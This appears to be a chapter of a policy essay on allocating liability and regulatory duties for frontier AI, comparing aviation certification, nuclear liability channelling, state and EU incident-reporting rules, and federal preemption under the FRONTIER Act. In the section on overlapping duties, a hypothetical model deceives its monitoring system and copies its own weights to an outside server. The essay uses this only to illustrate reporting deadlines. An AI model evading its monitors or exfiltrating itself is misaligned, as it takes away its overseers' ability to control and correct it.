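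Aviation also relies on states trusting one another's certificates, which they must accept if the certificates meet agreed minimum standards. No such standards exist for AI models, and even in aviation the trust can be misplaced. American regulators let Boeing's own staff do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the type on 11 March 2019, the EU the next day, and the United States, where it was designed, the day after that. The other states could protect themselves because an aircraft has to enter their airspace to be a danger there. A model can do harm in Japan while running on servers abroad, so Japan could not protect itself by banning the model from Japanese servers.

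### How nuclear liability avoids dividing it

The treaties on nuclear accidents take almost the opposite approach. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for the damage from an accident even if it was not at fault, and victims generally cannot sue anyone else. Lawyers call this channelling. The operator must carry insurance, and states may cap its liability. The courts of one country hear all the claims, usually the country where the accident happened, even if radiation crossed a border. For a power station, that is the operator's home country.

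Channelling spares victims from working out which of a hundred suppliers made the faulty part, and the suppliers don't each have to insure against the same disaster. Japan's law follows the same principle. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, liability fell on the plant's operator, TEPCO, and not on General Electric, which had designed some of the reactors. American sailors who had taken part in the relief effort sued both companies in California. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims, holding that Japanese law applied to those against General Electric and ruled them out.

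For AI, using a single court would be much better than applying ninety countries' laws to one pandemic. The Vienna Convention's rule on stolen nuclear material is even more useful. An operator can remain liable for damage from the material for up to twenty years after the theft. If developers were liable in the same way for harm done with stolen weights, they would have a strong reason to guard the weights, and their insurers would want to inspect the security.

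Channelling liability to one party is harder to justify once several parties control copies of a model. A nuclear plant has one operator, who controls the site, whereas a hosted model may have a developer, a cloud company and a business that added its own tools. If the developer alone were liable, the other two would have less reason to be careful. With open weights, the developer may not even know who is running the model. It would still make sense to hold the developer liable for publishing a model without proper tests, but much less sense to excuse a company that had deliberately removed the model's safeguards.

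Paying compensation is also a problem. Japan had required TEPCO to have ¥120 billion of cover for the site, but compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, most of which TEPCO could pay only with the government's help. An AI catastrophe could cost much more. A state outside the treaties may refuse to pay, as the Soviet Union did when radiation from Chernobyl damaged farming elsewhere in Europe.

Liability rules only determine who pays after an accident. To prevent accidents, states license and inspect nuclear plants, and the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety gives the licence holder the prime responsibility for safety. This principle is more useful for AI than strict channelling because one company can have the main responsibility while others also have duties.

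### What overlapping duties cost

When duties are divided among stages or states, one event can trigger several of them. Suppose the invented company discovers at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 that a model has deceived its monitoring system and copied its own weights to an outside server. The company sells the model in Europe, New York and Illinois, and has signed the EU's code of practice. If the incident meets each regime's definition and no life is in immediate danger, the company must report it to New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday, to the European Commission by Saturday and to California by 16 March.

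This is a nuisance but not a serious burden. One accurate account, ready in three days and sent to four offices, would meet most of the requirements. Legislators also drafted the three state laws to resemble one another. New York amended its law in March 2026 to align it with California's, according to the privacy association IAPP, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely mirrors both. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, call the remaining differences between the California and New York laws minor but meaningful.

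The more expensive differences are Illinois's yearly audit and the penalties. KPMG lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California, while other provisions allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. The laws may also diverge, because each state will review its definitions separately. If New York lowered its compute threshold and California did not, a company might have to treat a model as a frontier model only in New York.

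Directly conflicting duties are rarer than duplicate ones but much worse. If the American order on Fable 5 had still been in force in August 2026, when the European Commission's enforcement powers began, Anthropic could have needed an American licence to give European officials access that EU law required. Careful paperwork would not have resolved this conflict, because one government would have had to give way.

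The easiest way to reduce duplication is for one regime to accept compliance with another. The state laws already do this for incident reports. According to KPMG, a developer may follow federal reporting rules instead if they are at least as strict and are meant to address catastrophic risk. In California, the developer must declare that it is doing so, and a breach of the federal rule then counts as a breach of state law. California keeps its power to enforce, and the company avoids a second set of forms. States could do the same for audits, and the EU and the American states could accept each other's incident reports while keeping the right to ask further questions.

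### The push for one federal rule

Many in Washington would prefer to remove the overlap through preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, reads the vote as a clear rejection of preemption, but the vote did not settle the matter.

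President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Besides setting up the litigation task force, his December 2025 order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides some state AI laws where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says the order narrowed legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas but did not stop the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

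A statute could do much more. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, moved somewhat in that direction.

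#### What the bill would add

The bill puts tiered duties on companies and attaches some of them to particular stages. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer would have to report critical incidents and publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. Large developers would also have to register, publish a framework and hire an auditor every year. Very large developers would need a licensed outside body to continuously assess whether their precautions are adequate.

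The bill is better than the state laws in some ways. A theft of weights would be a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. These orders would also bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk.

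An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer's own group and successors, and those who know of the order and act together with them. It would not bind the programmer in Brazil who retrains a downloaded copy, even though it would cover the retrained model.

#### What the bill would take away

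States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the three state laws as the target. A state could still argue that a duty already in force in 2026 is not "new". Illinois might also keep its duty to safeguard weights, because that duty does not concern disclosure, audits or reporting.

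The bill would also preempt more than it regulates. Its duties apply only to developers above 10^26 operations, but its preemption clause defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. The ten-person firm would have no federal duty to report a catastrophic incident, and no state could impose one. The bill lets officials raise the compute and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so if small models became dangerous, only Congress could close the gap. It would be safer to preempt state duties only for the companies the federal law covers.

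#### Where the bill stands

H.R. 9925 went to two House committees on 23 July 2026 and has not become law, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats will control. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have worked on a separate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, override state laws and let the government block unsafe models.

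On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which law is more protective. Deadlines are easy to compare, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days. A yearly audit of whether a company kept its promises is harder to compare with a continuous assessment of whether those promises were good enough. Congress could avoid most of these disputes by comparing the laws duty by duty and letting a state add any requirement that a company can meet without breaking the federal one.
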